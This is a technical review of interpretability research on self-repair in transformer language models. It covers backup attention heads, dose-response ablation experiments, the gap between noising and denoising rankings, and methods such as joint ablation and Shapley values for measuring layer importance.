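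### Backup heads respond to an unfinished task

A backup has to detect that the usual component did not do its job. Rushing and Nanda propose that an earlier component writes a signal that a task needs doing. The first head able to perform the task does so, and probably also writes a signal that the task is finished. If a researcher ablates that head, the original signal is still in the residual stream, and a later head with the same ability responds to it.

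They tested this on the name movers in GPT-2 small by feeding the backups the residual stream that the name movers read. The backups then began to move names, so the same input can activate both groups. The test is drastic because it amounts to zeroing every attention head and MLP between the two groups. It also does not show which part of the missing output normally keeps the backups inactive.

The backup heads are also more active in the intact model than their name suggests. Gong and colleagues found that they already give the right name an average of 19% of their attention from the last token, compared with 3% for other heads. Head 10.6, one of the eight, gives it 29% but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Removing the name movers raises its contribution to 0.21. Such a head therefore does not have to find the right name from scratch when the name movers are removed.

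### Does ablation recruit backups or release opposition?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that an ablation can activate. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal only reduces this opposition. A single deletion cannot distinguish the two explanations because it compares just two states of the model, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention.

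#### The dose axis

Their main test was the true-or-false task described earlier, in which each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, so that one of the pair is true and the other false. Ahmad and colleagues call the one or two neurons that they manipulated in each model the "core". Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the current statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. They set the activation to

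$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a - a')$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron's value. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it is at the midpoint between its values on the true and false statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At $\lambda = -1$ it takes its value on the partner statement, which is an ordinary activation patch.

At each dose, they measured what a later unit contributed to the verdict. A unit here is a neuron or a single direction in which a layer writes. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core dosed to match, and recorded how far the logit margin for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution $E$ means that the unit supports the right verdict. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

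$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is the unit's contribution at the midpoint, where the core provides no information about truth. The slope $\gamma$ measures how the unit depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. The 52 offsetting units are counterweights and the 16 that moved with the intervention are relays, so 68 of the 81 units fit the law.

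The fitted lines for two counterweights in Mistral-7B show how different counterweights can be. The bottom row is a hypothetical component that stays inactive until the core's signal reverses.

| Unit | own | $\gamma$ | Intact ($\lambda = 1$) | Midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) | Full swap ($\lambda = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| Layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
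| Invented switch | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |

The neuron in layer 31 fits the description of released opposition because it works against the verdict in the intact model, and its opposition shrinks as the core's signal weakens. The neuron in layer 24 contributes almost nothing in the intact model but supports the verdict once the signal is gone. It counts as a counterweight because its response is proportional to the dose, although it would look like a backup if we compared only its contributions before and after an ablation.

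#### How well the line holds

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses 1, 0 and −1, then tested it on the half doses, ½ and −½. The median prediction error was 9% of each unit's range. In the four models, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the half doses.

The half doses lie between points already used for the fit, so the line would have predicted them fairly well for any smooth response. Linear interpolation between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error on the new values, and a curve through the three original points did better still. The response is therefore graded but slightly curved. Past a full swap it levels off, and the line no longer predicts it.

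A graded average also does not rule out switches on individual prompts. Each measurement averages several hundred pairs of statements, so the average could still rise smoothly if a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair.

The weights provide some evidence that the coupling exists before any intervention. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the match predicted the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, and it did not predict whether the unit was a counterweight or a relay.

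The experiment used a single task and a narrow selection of units, so it still supports only limited conclusions about whole models. Ahmad and colleagues addressed part of this problem by repeating it on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already identified the important heads.

There, the researchers swapped the two names in the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads in the known circuit come late enough to respond, and seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times that of the next head. One exception, 11.10, had a curved response that became almost straight when the researchers also held 10.7 fixed, so it had apparently been responding through 10.7. The other two, both documented backups, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

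#### Where the two accounts conflict

One of those two backups is head 10.6, whose contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. Both results could be right, because the experiments differ. Gong and colleagues zeroed three name movers and measured the head's direct contribution to the logits, while Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal in two and measured the head's total effect. When Ahmad and colleagues chose the replacement values differently, they found reliable slopes for all ten heads, including 10.6. Head 10.6 is therefore weak evidence that a component can respond only to a deletion.

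Gong and colleagues also varied the strength of their ablation, and the result favours a graded response. They reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured how much the logit difference fell when they then removed a backup:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further fall from removing a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

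Each step adds about 0.014, with no sign of a threshold. These are averages over the eight backup heads, so a single head could behave differently.

Gong and colleagues' measurements also suggest that recruitment and released suppression happen together. When they removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the 133 heads outside both groups rose from −0.77 to +0.39, about as much as the backups' contribution did. The negative starting value and the steep slope of head 10.7 suggest that released suppression is part of this increase, but they do not break the increase down by head.

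Most of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish the sign of a component's contribution from the shape of its response. A component can contribute nothing in the intact model and still have a fixed, graded coupling to the component that is ablated, as the neuron in layer 24 seems to. The two accounts conflict only over components that have no such coupling and start to respond when the ablation is strong enough. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup of this kind could be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every individual measurement of the intact model, but the proof does not show that trained models contain such backups. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule them out.

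The dose axis may also explain why self-repair looks so noisy. An ordinary ablation sets the core to a value whose dose the researcher did not choose. In the true-or-false task, a replacement from a statement of the same kind barely changes the signal, while one from the opposite kind reverses it. Even mean ablation reached doses of about 5 on some pairs, because the dose becomes very large when the two statements produce nearly the same activation. In the IOI task, mean ablation pushed head 9.6 outside its natural range on 40% of the pairs but head 9.9 on only 8%. It is not yet known whether these unchosen doses account for the noise that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text, because such text has no ready-made pairs from which to calculate a dose.

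### Why does self-repair exist at all?

These mechanisms describe how a model compensates, but not why training would produce a model that does. Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still compensated.

A weaker version of the idea, natural dropout, needs no special training technique. A head does not detect its cue in every text, so later components often have to work without its output. Training would then favour components that can supply what is missing. The evidence is indirect. Rushing and Nanda report that backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. This would happen if they covered cases that the earlier heads miss, but also if the two groups of heads had learned overlapping skills.

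The capacity seems to come from pretraining. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the base versions of their four models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the main compensating units responded there too. In the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, these units restored a larger share of the lost verdict before instruction training than after it.

#### Recovery from corrupted inputs

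Models can also compensate for corrupted text without having trained on any. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on intact number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers in the prompt. The models could often still continue the sequence. In the early layers, inserting clean activations had the largest effect at the corrupted positions. In later layers, the largest effect shifted to intact positions and finally to the last token.

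Robustness to a corrupted prompt resembles self-repair, but Garg and Beck treat self-repair as a "related but distinct" problem. With a corrupted prompt, every component runs normally and can use the undamaged part of the sequence. In an ablation, the prompt is intact and the experimenter overwrites a component's output. Garg and Beck also ablated up to all eight heads in one layer and found that accuracy, averaged over the choice of layer, stayed close to normal. Since they measured accuracy, this result could reflect passive redundancy. Their experiments show that a kind of robustness can arise without training for it, but are not evidence that later components compensate for an ablation.

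#### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda find self-repair less surprising under the iterative inference hypothesis. In this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. An ablation leaves a larger error, and later layers correct what they can, so self-repair would not require dedicated backup components.

Several observations fit this picture. Models build up their predictions over many layers and can remain fairly accurate without the last one. Heads at different depths can do the same job, as the name movers and their backups do. Rushing and Nanda also looked for heads that respond to their own output by adding a head's output back into its input. The more of its own output they added to the input of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, the less the head contributed, as one would expect if it stops contributing once its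 task is done. However, other heads contributed more, and some did a mixture of both.

There is also evidence against iterative inference. Some tasks need several steps in a fixed order. In the IOI task, the name movers rely on another group of heads for information about which name to avoid, and a later layer cannot easily make up for a missing step of this kind. Rushing and Nanda add, from what they call anecdotal observation, that models do not seem to repair previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before, or induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Newer work by Gong and colleagues weakens this observation for induction heads. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, they looked for heads that became more important after they removed the main induction heads. Adding these heads to the known circuit explained the behaviour better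 than adding random heads. Iterative inference may therefore describe some tasks well and others poorly.

#### Artefacts of unnatural activations

Some self-repair may be a by-product of the experiment, since an ablation can put the model into a state that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed self-repair was purposeful, but changed their minds because the normalisation effect follows from the arithmetic of dividing by a smaller vector length. They suspect that other cases have similarly mundane causes.

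Unnatural activations cannot easily explain all of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues found compensation at doses between 1 and −1, where each core neuron stays within the range set by two real statements. The combination of activations may still be unusual, because the rest of the model is processing only one of those statements. The backup name movers are harder to dismiss as an artefact, since they also work on ordinary text in an unaltered model.

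## How does self-repair distort a layer's score?

Whatever its cause, self-repair changes what an ablation measures. A small invented model makes the effect easy to calculate. The prompt carries a task signal $u$, which equals 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Four components add to the logit of the right answer:

- Layer A writes $P = u$.
- Backup B comes after A and writes $0.5\max(0, u - P)$, half of whatever A fails to supply.
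- An eraser, also after A, writes $-0.25P$.
- Layer C writes $0.5u$ and does not respond to A.

All four write zero on the corrupted prompt, so noising a component is the same as zero-ablating it here.

| Run | A | B | Eraser | C | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Noise A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Noise B | 4 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Noise C | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
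| Noise A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Denoise A | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A adds 4 to the logit, but its noising score is 1. Without A, the eraser no longer subtracts 1 and the backup adds 2, so later components restore 3 of the 4 lost, or 75%. That is close to the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B.

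B scores 0 by both methods, but removing it once A is gone lowers the logit by 2. A researcher who dismissed B because of its score would miss the component that keeps the model working without A.

The ranking also changes. A contributes twice as much as C, and denoising ranks A first, but noising ranks C first because later layers compensate for A but not for C. If a layer contributes $d$ and later layers restore a share $s$ of it, its noising score is $d(1-s)$. If $s$ were the same for every layer, all scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. Here $s$ is 0.75 for A and 0 for C, so A would have to contribute more than four times as much as C to rank first under noising.

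### Interaction with the rest of the model

The gap between A's two scores is the interaction term defined earlier, $5 - 3 - 4 + 0 = -2$. It comes entirely from the backup, the only component whose output depends on A and the prompt signal in combination. The eraser lowers both scores by 1, so it doesn't affect the gap.

In a real transformer, such interactions arise because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the patched output and whatever bypasses it in the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula for their size. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Then

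$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is an average of the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the stream. These derivatives measure how curved the later computation is. Similar prompts keep the interaction small because both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are then small.

To see how much this affects rankings, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Their tasks included subject-verb agreement, IOI, and "greater than", in which a model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

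| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater than | A different starting year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater than | A different starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

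In the bottom two rows, the two rankings of heads are nearly unrelated. Changing only the prompts lowers the correlation for IOI in GPT-2 small from 0.919 to 0.509.

Some benchmarks for interpretability methods would hardly reveal this distortion. They use transformers compiled from known programs, so that researchers can check a method's answer. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere.

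On the IOI task, name mover 9.9 has the highest denoising score of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, at 2.575. An interaction of −2.281 reduces its noising score to 0.294, which ranks 12th. The four backup heads that behave much like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising score, but between 15th and 128th by noising score.

Denoising can miss heads that noising finds. Nine heads in the same circuit detect that a name occurs twice or pass that information on. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26, the size of the published circuit, but denoising places only one of them there, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for these heads to work on. When the prompts differ only by a swap of the two names, the two rankings nearly agree, but noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26.

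The interaction term also does not identify which components a head interacts with. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers have about the same noising score whether or not the name movers are present, so their negative interaction must come from elsewhere in the model. The scores of other backups do change without the name movers. Head 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switches from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

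### When a backup looks like an irrelevant component

A better score for the intact model would not necessarily find B. Gong and colleagues define an intact-state score as one that depends only on three properties of a component, which the researcher measures while everything else is in place:

- its activation;
- the output's sensitivity to a small change in that activation;
- the effect of ablating the component alone.

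Their Proposition 1 states that two components in a model can have identical values on all three, yet only one of them becomes important after some other set of components is removed. Any score computed on the intact model must therefore be the same for both.

We can extend the invented model with a layer N that always writes zero. On the clean prompt, B also writes zero, so removing either layer changes nothing. Adding the same small amount to either layer's output would move the logit equally. If A is missing, removing B lowers the logit by 2, while removing N still changes nothing.

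Trained models may be less extreme. Gong and colleagues tested how well four intact-state scores distinguish the eight backups in GPT-2 small among 141 candidate heads. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Ablating heads one at a time gave 0.603, and the best gradient-based score gave 0.665. Intact-state scores contain some information about these backups, but far too little to identify them.

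Even these known backups may be a biased sample. Ahmad and colleagues point out that every compensating component found before their study sits in a late layer. They attribute this to the usual way of measuring compensation, which becomes less reliable further from the output. Earlier layers could therefore contain backups that nobody has noticed.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In the earlier comparison of noising and denoising, the case that needed both inputs is what Heimersheim and Nanda call an AND gate, and the case where either was enough is an OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separate amounts. They derive which inputs each method can find:

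| Gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs | None or some |
| OR | None or some | All inputs |
| ADDER | All inputs | All inputs |

Some search methods remove components permanently as they go. Suppose such a search tests the two inputs of an OR gate in turn. Removing the first has no effect, so the search discards it, which makes the second indispensable, and the search keeps it. The order of the tests therefore determines which input is kept. Single-layer scoring restores each component before testing the next, so it would miss both inputs.

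Chen and colleagues studied individual connections between components of GPT-2 small. They classed a connection as part of an OR gate if denoising found it and noising missed it. In the IOI task, nearly all connections into an OR gate came from heads with the same function, whereas connections into an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates hold interchangeable backups. Chen and colleagues also checked that removing one connection from an OR gate changes the output little, but this is weak confirmation because they had selected connections that noising missed.

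Real components often don't fit a single gate exactly. In the invented model, A and C form an ADDER, but B replaces only half of what A writes, so A and B form only a partial OR gate. The sign of an interaction can also be misleading. In GPT-2 small, the heads that detect the repeated name have a positive interaction, as the inputs of an AND gate would, and so do heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct name's logit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing head 8.6, which helps the model avoid the repeated name, makes the detecting heads less useful but halves the harm done by 10.7 and 11.10.

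### Scores do not add up across components

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then select a group. For two components with noising scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the joint effect is

$$Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{without A and B}} = s_A + s_B + x_{AB}$$

In the invented model, the joint effect is the sum of the two single scores and the cross-interaction $x_{AB}$, so $3 = 1 + 0 + 2$. The cross-interaction is positive because A matters more once B is gone. For a larger group, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of all single scores plus one such term for every subgroup of two or more. A model with 28 layers has 28 single-layer scores and more than 268 million of these terms.

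Even the direction of a component's effect can depend on which other components are ablated. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is ablated.

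Most of this evidence concerns heads. *Accordion* (2026) tests whole layers in a model that runs some of its layers twice. It removes what a layer adds on its second pass, first for one layer at a time and then for three together. In four of eight groups, the joint removal raised the model's loss by at most a third of the sum of the single effects. In one of these, the loss rose by 8.07, compared with a sum of 24.65. In the other four groups, the joint effect was within 6% of the sum. Adding up single-layer scores can therefore also overstate the effect of a group of layers. The experiment does not identify the cause, and results for repeated layers may not carry over to ordinary models.

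Gradient scores take less compute than ablation, but the two methods can rank components very differently. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort short lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked each model's 20 components (16 heads and 4 MLPs) by the size of the loss gradient for their weights, and again by how far accuracy fell when mean ablation removed each one. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting, where individual models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

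Ye uses the term "Gradient Bloats" for components that rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, removing one Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. Ye concludes that joint ablation does 14 times the damage that the individual results predict.

That figure exaggerates the effect because it is the joint drop divided by the average single drop. If the components were independent, the joint drop should equal the sum of the single drops. The paper does not state how many components each joint ablation removed, but its counts by layer imply about 3.5 Bloat heads per model. The single drops would then sum to about 11 points, which makes the joint drop roughly four times as large as expected. The excess also varies between models. In one model, removing a single Bloat head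 lowered performance by 9 points on average, and removing them jointly lowered it by 14, which is less than the 18 points expected from even two independent heads.

A fourfold excess is still substantial, and it weakens Ye's main conclusion. Ye treats single ablation as the true measure of importance and concludes that gradients overvalue the Bloats. But the joint results suggest that single ablation undervalues them, since they matter a great deal as a group. In the sorting task, removing the two leading Bloats lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, while removing the two leading "Hidden Heroes" (components that gradients rank far lower than ablation does) lowered it by 13.9. Passive redundancy could explain this result as well as self-repair could, because Ye measured accuracy and did not check whether the remaining components changed their outputs.

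### Is self-repair a confounder?

In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes one appear to influence the other. The prompt signal is a confounder in the invented model. It drives both A and C, so across prompts with different values of $u$, the logit rises by 1.25 for each unit that A writes. A and the eraser account for only 0.75 of this. C supplies the other 0.5, which a researcher who only observed the model would attribute to A.

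An intervention prevents this mistake because, as McGrath and colleagues explain, forcing a component to a value cuts its incoming connections in the causal graph. The prompt then no longer determines A's output, and C's output is the same whether or not A is present. But noising A lowers the logit by only 0.25 per unit of A's output (1 for 4 units), while A and the eraser account for 0.75 per unit. The backup's response offsets the other 0.5. The ablation caused that response, so the response is not a common cause of A's output and the logit.

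Self-repair is therefore a confounder only in the loose sense that it undermines the inference from a layer's score to its role in the intact model, not in the technical sense. The standard remedies for confounding do not help, because the intervention has already removed any common cause, and averaging over more prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the same total effect.

"Interaction" is the more accurate term, and an interaction need not count as an error. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting it as a finding in its own right, because its sign and size help distinguish backups from components that depend on others.

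### Does the total effect answer the wrong question?

A's score of 1 is arguably correct, because an ablation score estimates the total effect, and deleting A from the model does lower the logit by 1. For an engineer who wants to delete exactly one layer, the score should include the effect of self-repair.

The objection is correct, but it does not cover the most common uses of the scores. Suppose the engineer wants to delete two of A, B and C. The scores are 1, 0 and 2, so removing A and B should do the least damage, with a predicted total of 1. Removing them actually does 3 units of damage, whereas removing B and C does only 2. The total effect also does not show what A did in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, when it has a large direct effect that later components repair perfectly.

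Lawyers and philosophers know this problem as a failure of the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives the example of an assassin who poisons a drink that a backup assassin would otherwise have poisoned. The victim would have died either way, so the poisoner fails the test even though he plainly caused the death.

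Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, identifies backup heads and the hydra effect as cases of what philosophers call preemption. He distinguishes preemption from overdetermination, in which several causes are active at once and each would have been enough. Passive redundancy is a case of overdetermination. Preemption and overdetermination both lead researchers who test one component at a time to miss real causes.

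McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causality, which ask what caused a particular event, could help decide which layer is responsible for an output. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern's modified definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also uses, repeats the but-for test while holding some other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw caused it to break.

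The same test shows that A is a cause of the output in the invented model. If B stays at its actual output of 0, removing A lowers the logit from 5 to 2, an effect of 3. If the eraser also stays at −1, the logit falls to 1, and the effect is 4, which is A's direct effect. The definition permits either choice of what to hold fixed, so it establishes that A is a cause but not whether its effect is 3 or 4.

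Under this definition, B is not a cause of the logit on this prompt, because the test can hold A only at its actual output of 4, and removing B then makes no difference. B's score of 0 is therefore correct for this prompt. It misleads only if a researcher takes it to mean that B would also be unnecessary in a model without A.

### How often does this change which components look important?

Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits. The search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and importance is heavy-tailed (a few components matter far more than the rest). Suppose one head contributes 3 logits and a typical head contributes 0.05. If later components restore 70% of the large contribution, 0.9 logits remain, still 18 times the typical value. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise expect that 30% of a large effect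 will usually be visible.

Head 9.9 is a hard test of this argument, because interaction removes 89% of its denoising score. It still ranks 12th of 144 heads by noising, so a search that kept the top 26 would find it, though one that kept only the top ten would miss it.

Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that on narrow sets of prompts, self-repair can be complete or even exceed the original contribution, which leaves no positive effect to detect. If the amount of repair differs between components, those with scores near the threshold can also end up on the wrong side of it.

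The argument also does not apply to dormant backups. A strong component can still stand out after losing most of its score, but a backup like B has a score of zero.

A heavy-tailed distribution of importance is less reassuring for whole layers than for components such as heads. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, most of them irrelevant to a given task, but only a few dozen layers. Each layer's score combines the work of many heads, so layer scores may be much closer together. Methods that choose a fixed number of layers also depend on the middle of the ranking, where a heavy tail doesn't help. To pick the top eight of 28 layers, as Zuo, Huang and Wang did for fine-tuning, an engineer has to distinguish the eighth from the ninth. If those two contribute 1.0 and 0.9 logits, and later layers restore 60% of the first and 50% of the second, their scores are 0.40 and 0.45, and the engineer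 picks the wrong one.

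## How can importance be measured when layers compensate for one another?

An engineer who distrusts a single-layer ranking can correct it in several ways. The corrections disagree because they answer different questions, as the invented model shows:

| Component | Noising | Denoising | Direct contribution | Average over all subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B (backup) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
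| Eraser | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only C gets the same score in every column. An engineer deciding whether to delete A needs its score of 1, because the score of 4 measures how much A writes. B gets credit only in the last column, which averages over versions of the model with some components missing.

### Direct contribution and total effect

The correction that needs the least compute is to report both the direct contribution and the total effect of every layer. In a 32-layer model, this takes one intact run for all the direct contributions and 32 ablated runs for the total effects. The difference between a layer's two values is the net compensation, which is 3 for A.

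A researcher can divide this gap among later components by also recording, as McGrath and colleagues did, what they write during each ablation. For A, the eraser accounts for 1 and the backup for 2, and only the backup's share makes the noising score too low.

The comparison works best for late layers. For an early layer that acts mainly through later ones, the gap mostly reflects what those later layers normally compute. The direct contribution also does not show whether a dormant backup exists.

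### Freezing and path patching

Freezing every later component at its intact output leaves only the direct effect of an ablation. Freezing just a chosen set $X$ shows how much of the repair depends on that set's response. Gong and colleagues measure this as

$$\text{repair}(X \mid S) = m(S\text{ ablated}) - m(S\text{ ablated},\ X\text{ frozen})$$

where $S$ is the ablated set and $m$ the logit difference. In the invented model, the logit is 4 without A and 2 if B is also frozen at 0, so B carries 2 units of repair. Each choice of $X$ costs one extra run.

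Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers, alters only chosen routes through the model. A 32-layer model has 496 routes from an earlier layer to a later one and 32 direct routes from a layer to the logits, so testing each route once takes 528 runs.

Both techniques separate a layer's own effect from other layers' response to its removal, but they can also stop later layers from using its output as they normally would. Freezing everything after an early layer would make that layer look useless. The frozen outputs also come from a run with no layer removed, and any components left free may adjust to the mismatch.

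Freezing the normalisation factors takes almost no extra work, since the researcher only has to save them during the intact run and reuse them. Gong and colleagues first checked that reusing them without an ablation reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. Freezing them stops normalisation from rescaling what remains after an ablation, but heads and MLPs can still compensate.

### Noising and denoising together

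Scoring 32 layers in both directions takes 64 patched runs and two unpatched ones. The same runs provide the four outputs needed for each layer's interaction term, so the researcher can see which layers' two scores differ and in which direction.

A layer can have a backup role even if its interaction term is zero. B's term is $5 - 0 - 5 + 0 = 0$ because its output is zero on both prompts. A real example is head 10.2 in GPT-2 small, for which Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an interaction of only −0.07, although its noising score rises sixfold once the name movers are removed.

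Chen and colleagues used both noising and denoising to search for circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task. Their search minimises the sum of two errors. The first is how far the circuit's output is from the model's when noise replaces everything outside the circuit, and the second is the equivalent error for denoising. They added this objective to three existing search methods and compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, in GPT-2 small.

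Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone, which suggests that it contained more of the redundant routes. The circuits found with both also varied less between random seeds. They reproduced the model's normal output no better, as expected, because a single route through an OR gate is enough to reproduce it. The extra runs are therefore most useful for finding every component that supports a behaviour, for example to remove that behaviour.

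### Ablating pairs and bands of layers

Joint ablation tests redundancy directly, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. For a model with 32 layers, the counts are:

| Layers ablated together | Runs |
|---|---|
| One | 32 |
| Four neighbours | 29 |
| Any two | 496 |
| Any three | 4,960 |
| Any eight | 10,518,300 |
| Any subset | about 4.3 billion |

Ablating every pair of layers takes little compute. Gong and colleagues ablated each of the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, on 48 short prompts in 180 seconds on one GPU. Ablating two layers should take about as long as ablating one head, so testing all 496 pairs would add roughly a minute and a half to the 32 single-layer ablations.

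The cross-interaction of two layers is their joint effect minus their two single scores. It is positive when one layer backs up the other, and a negative value usually means that one layer relies on the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs of attention heads, each combining a head that detects a repeated name with a head that uses this information to avoid the name. All 36 pairs had negative values, the lowest being −0.503.

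Ablating layers in pairs still misses redundancy among three or more layers. If any one of three layers is enough for the task, ablating one or two of them has no effect. Removing two whole layers also shifts the model's activations further from those that occurred in training, so some of the joint damage may be an artefact of that shift.

#### When a band is safer than one layer

Single-layer rankings can also fail simply because two layers score too similarly to separate. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mixture-of-experts models, which replace the usual MLP with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

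Lu and colleagues applied causal tracing to factual prompts. They restored the output of one layer's experts at the last token and measured how much of the logit difference returned. They selected the best layer on 128 facts and tested it on another 128. In Mixtral 8x7B, layer 19 scored highest on the first set. On the second, it scored +0.457 and layer 21 scored +0.496. The 95% interval for layer 19 ran from 0.331 to 0.579, so the data cannot establish which of the two matters more. Lu and colleagues therefore treat layer 19 as part of a broader band of middle layers.

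A similar problem appeared inside layer 19. The expert the researchers had selected restored only 0.099 on average, less than other active experts did on the same prompts. The pair of experts chosen by the router restored 0.303 more than randomly chosen pairs, so the effect was more clearly attributable to the pair than to either expert alone.

Not every model needs a band of layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 was the strongest in both rounds, with +0.901 in the second. The Mixtral result is not evidence of self-repair, because the researchers did not restore layers 19 and 21 together, but it shows that the strongest layer can easily change even with 128 facts. Zuo, Huang and Wang score layers on 30 inputs by default, which would usually leave more uncertainty.

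Scoring a band of layers jointly captures any redundancy within the band and avoids having to choose between layers with nearly equal scores. The bands should overlap, since fixed blocks could separate a layer from its backup. In Chinchilla 7B, attention layer 20 compensated for layer 18, and a boundary after layer 19 would have put them in different blocks.

### Averaging over subsets

The last column of the first table contains Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Imagine adding the layers to an empty model in a random order. A layer's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

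$$\phi_i = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{orders}}\big[\,Y(\text{earlier arrivals and } i) - Y(\text{earlier arrivals})\,\big]$$

In the invented model, A contributes 4 if it is added before B and the eraser. If B is already present, A contributes only 2, because B stops writing its 2 units. The values sum to the full output of 5, and A and B share credit for the part that either could supply.

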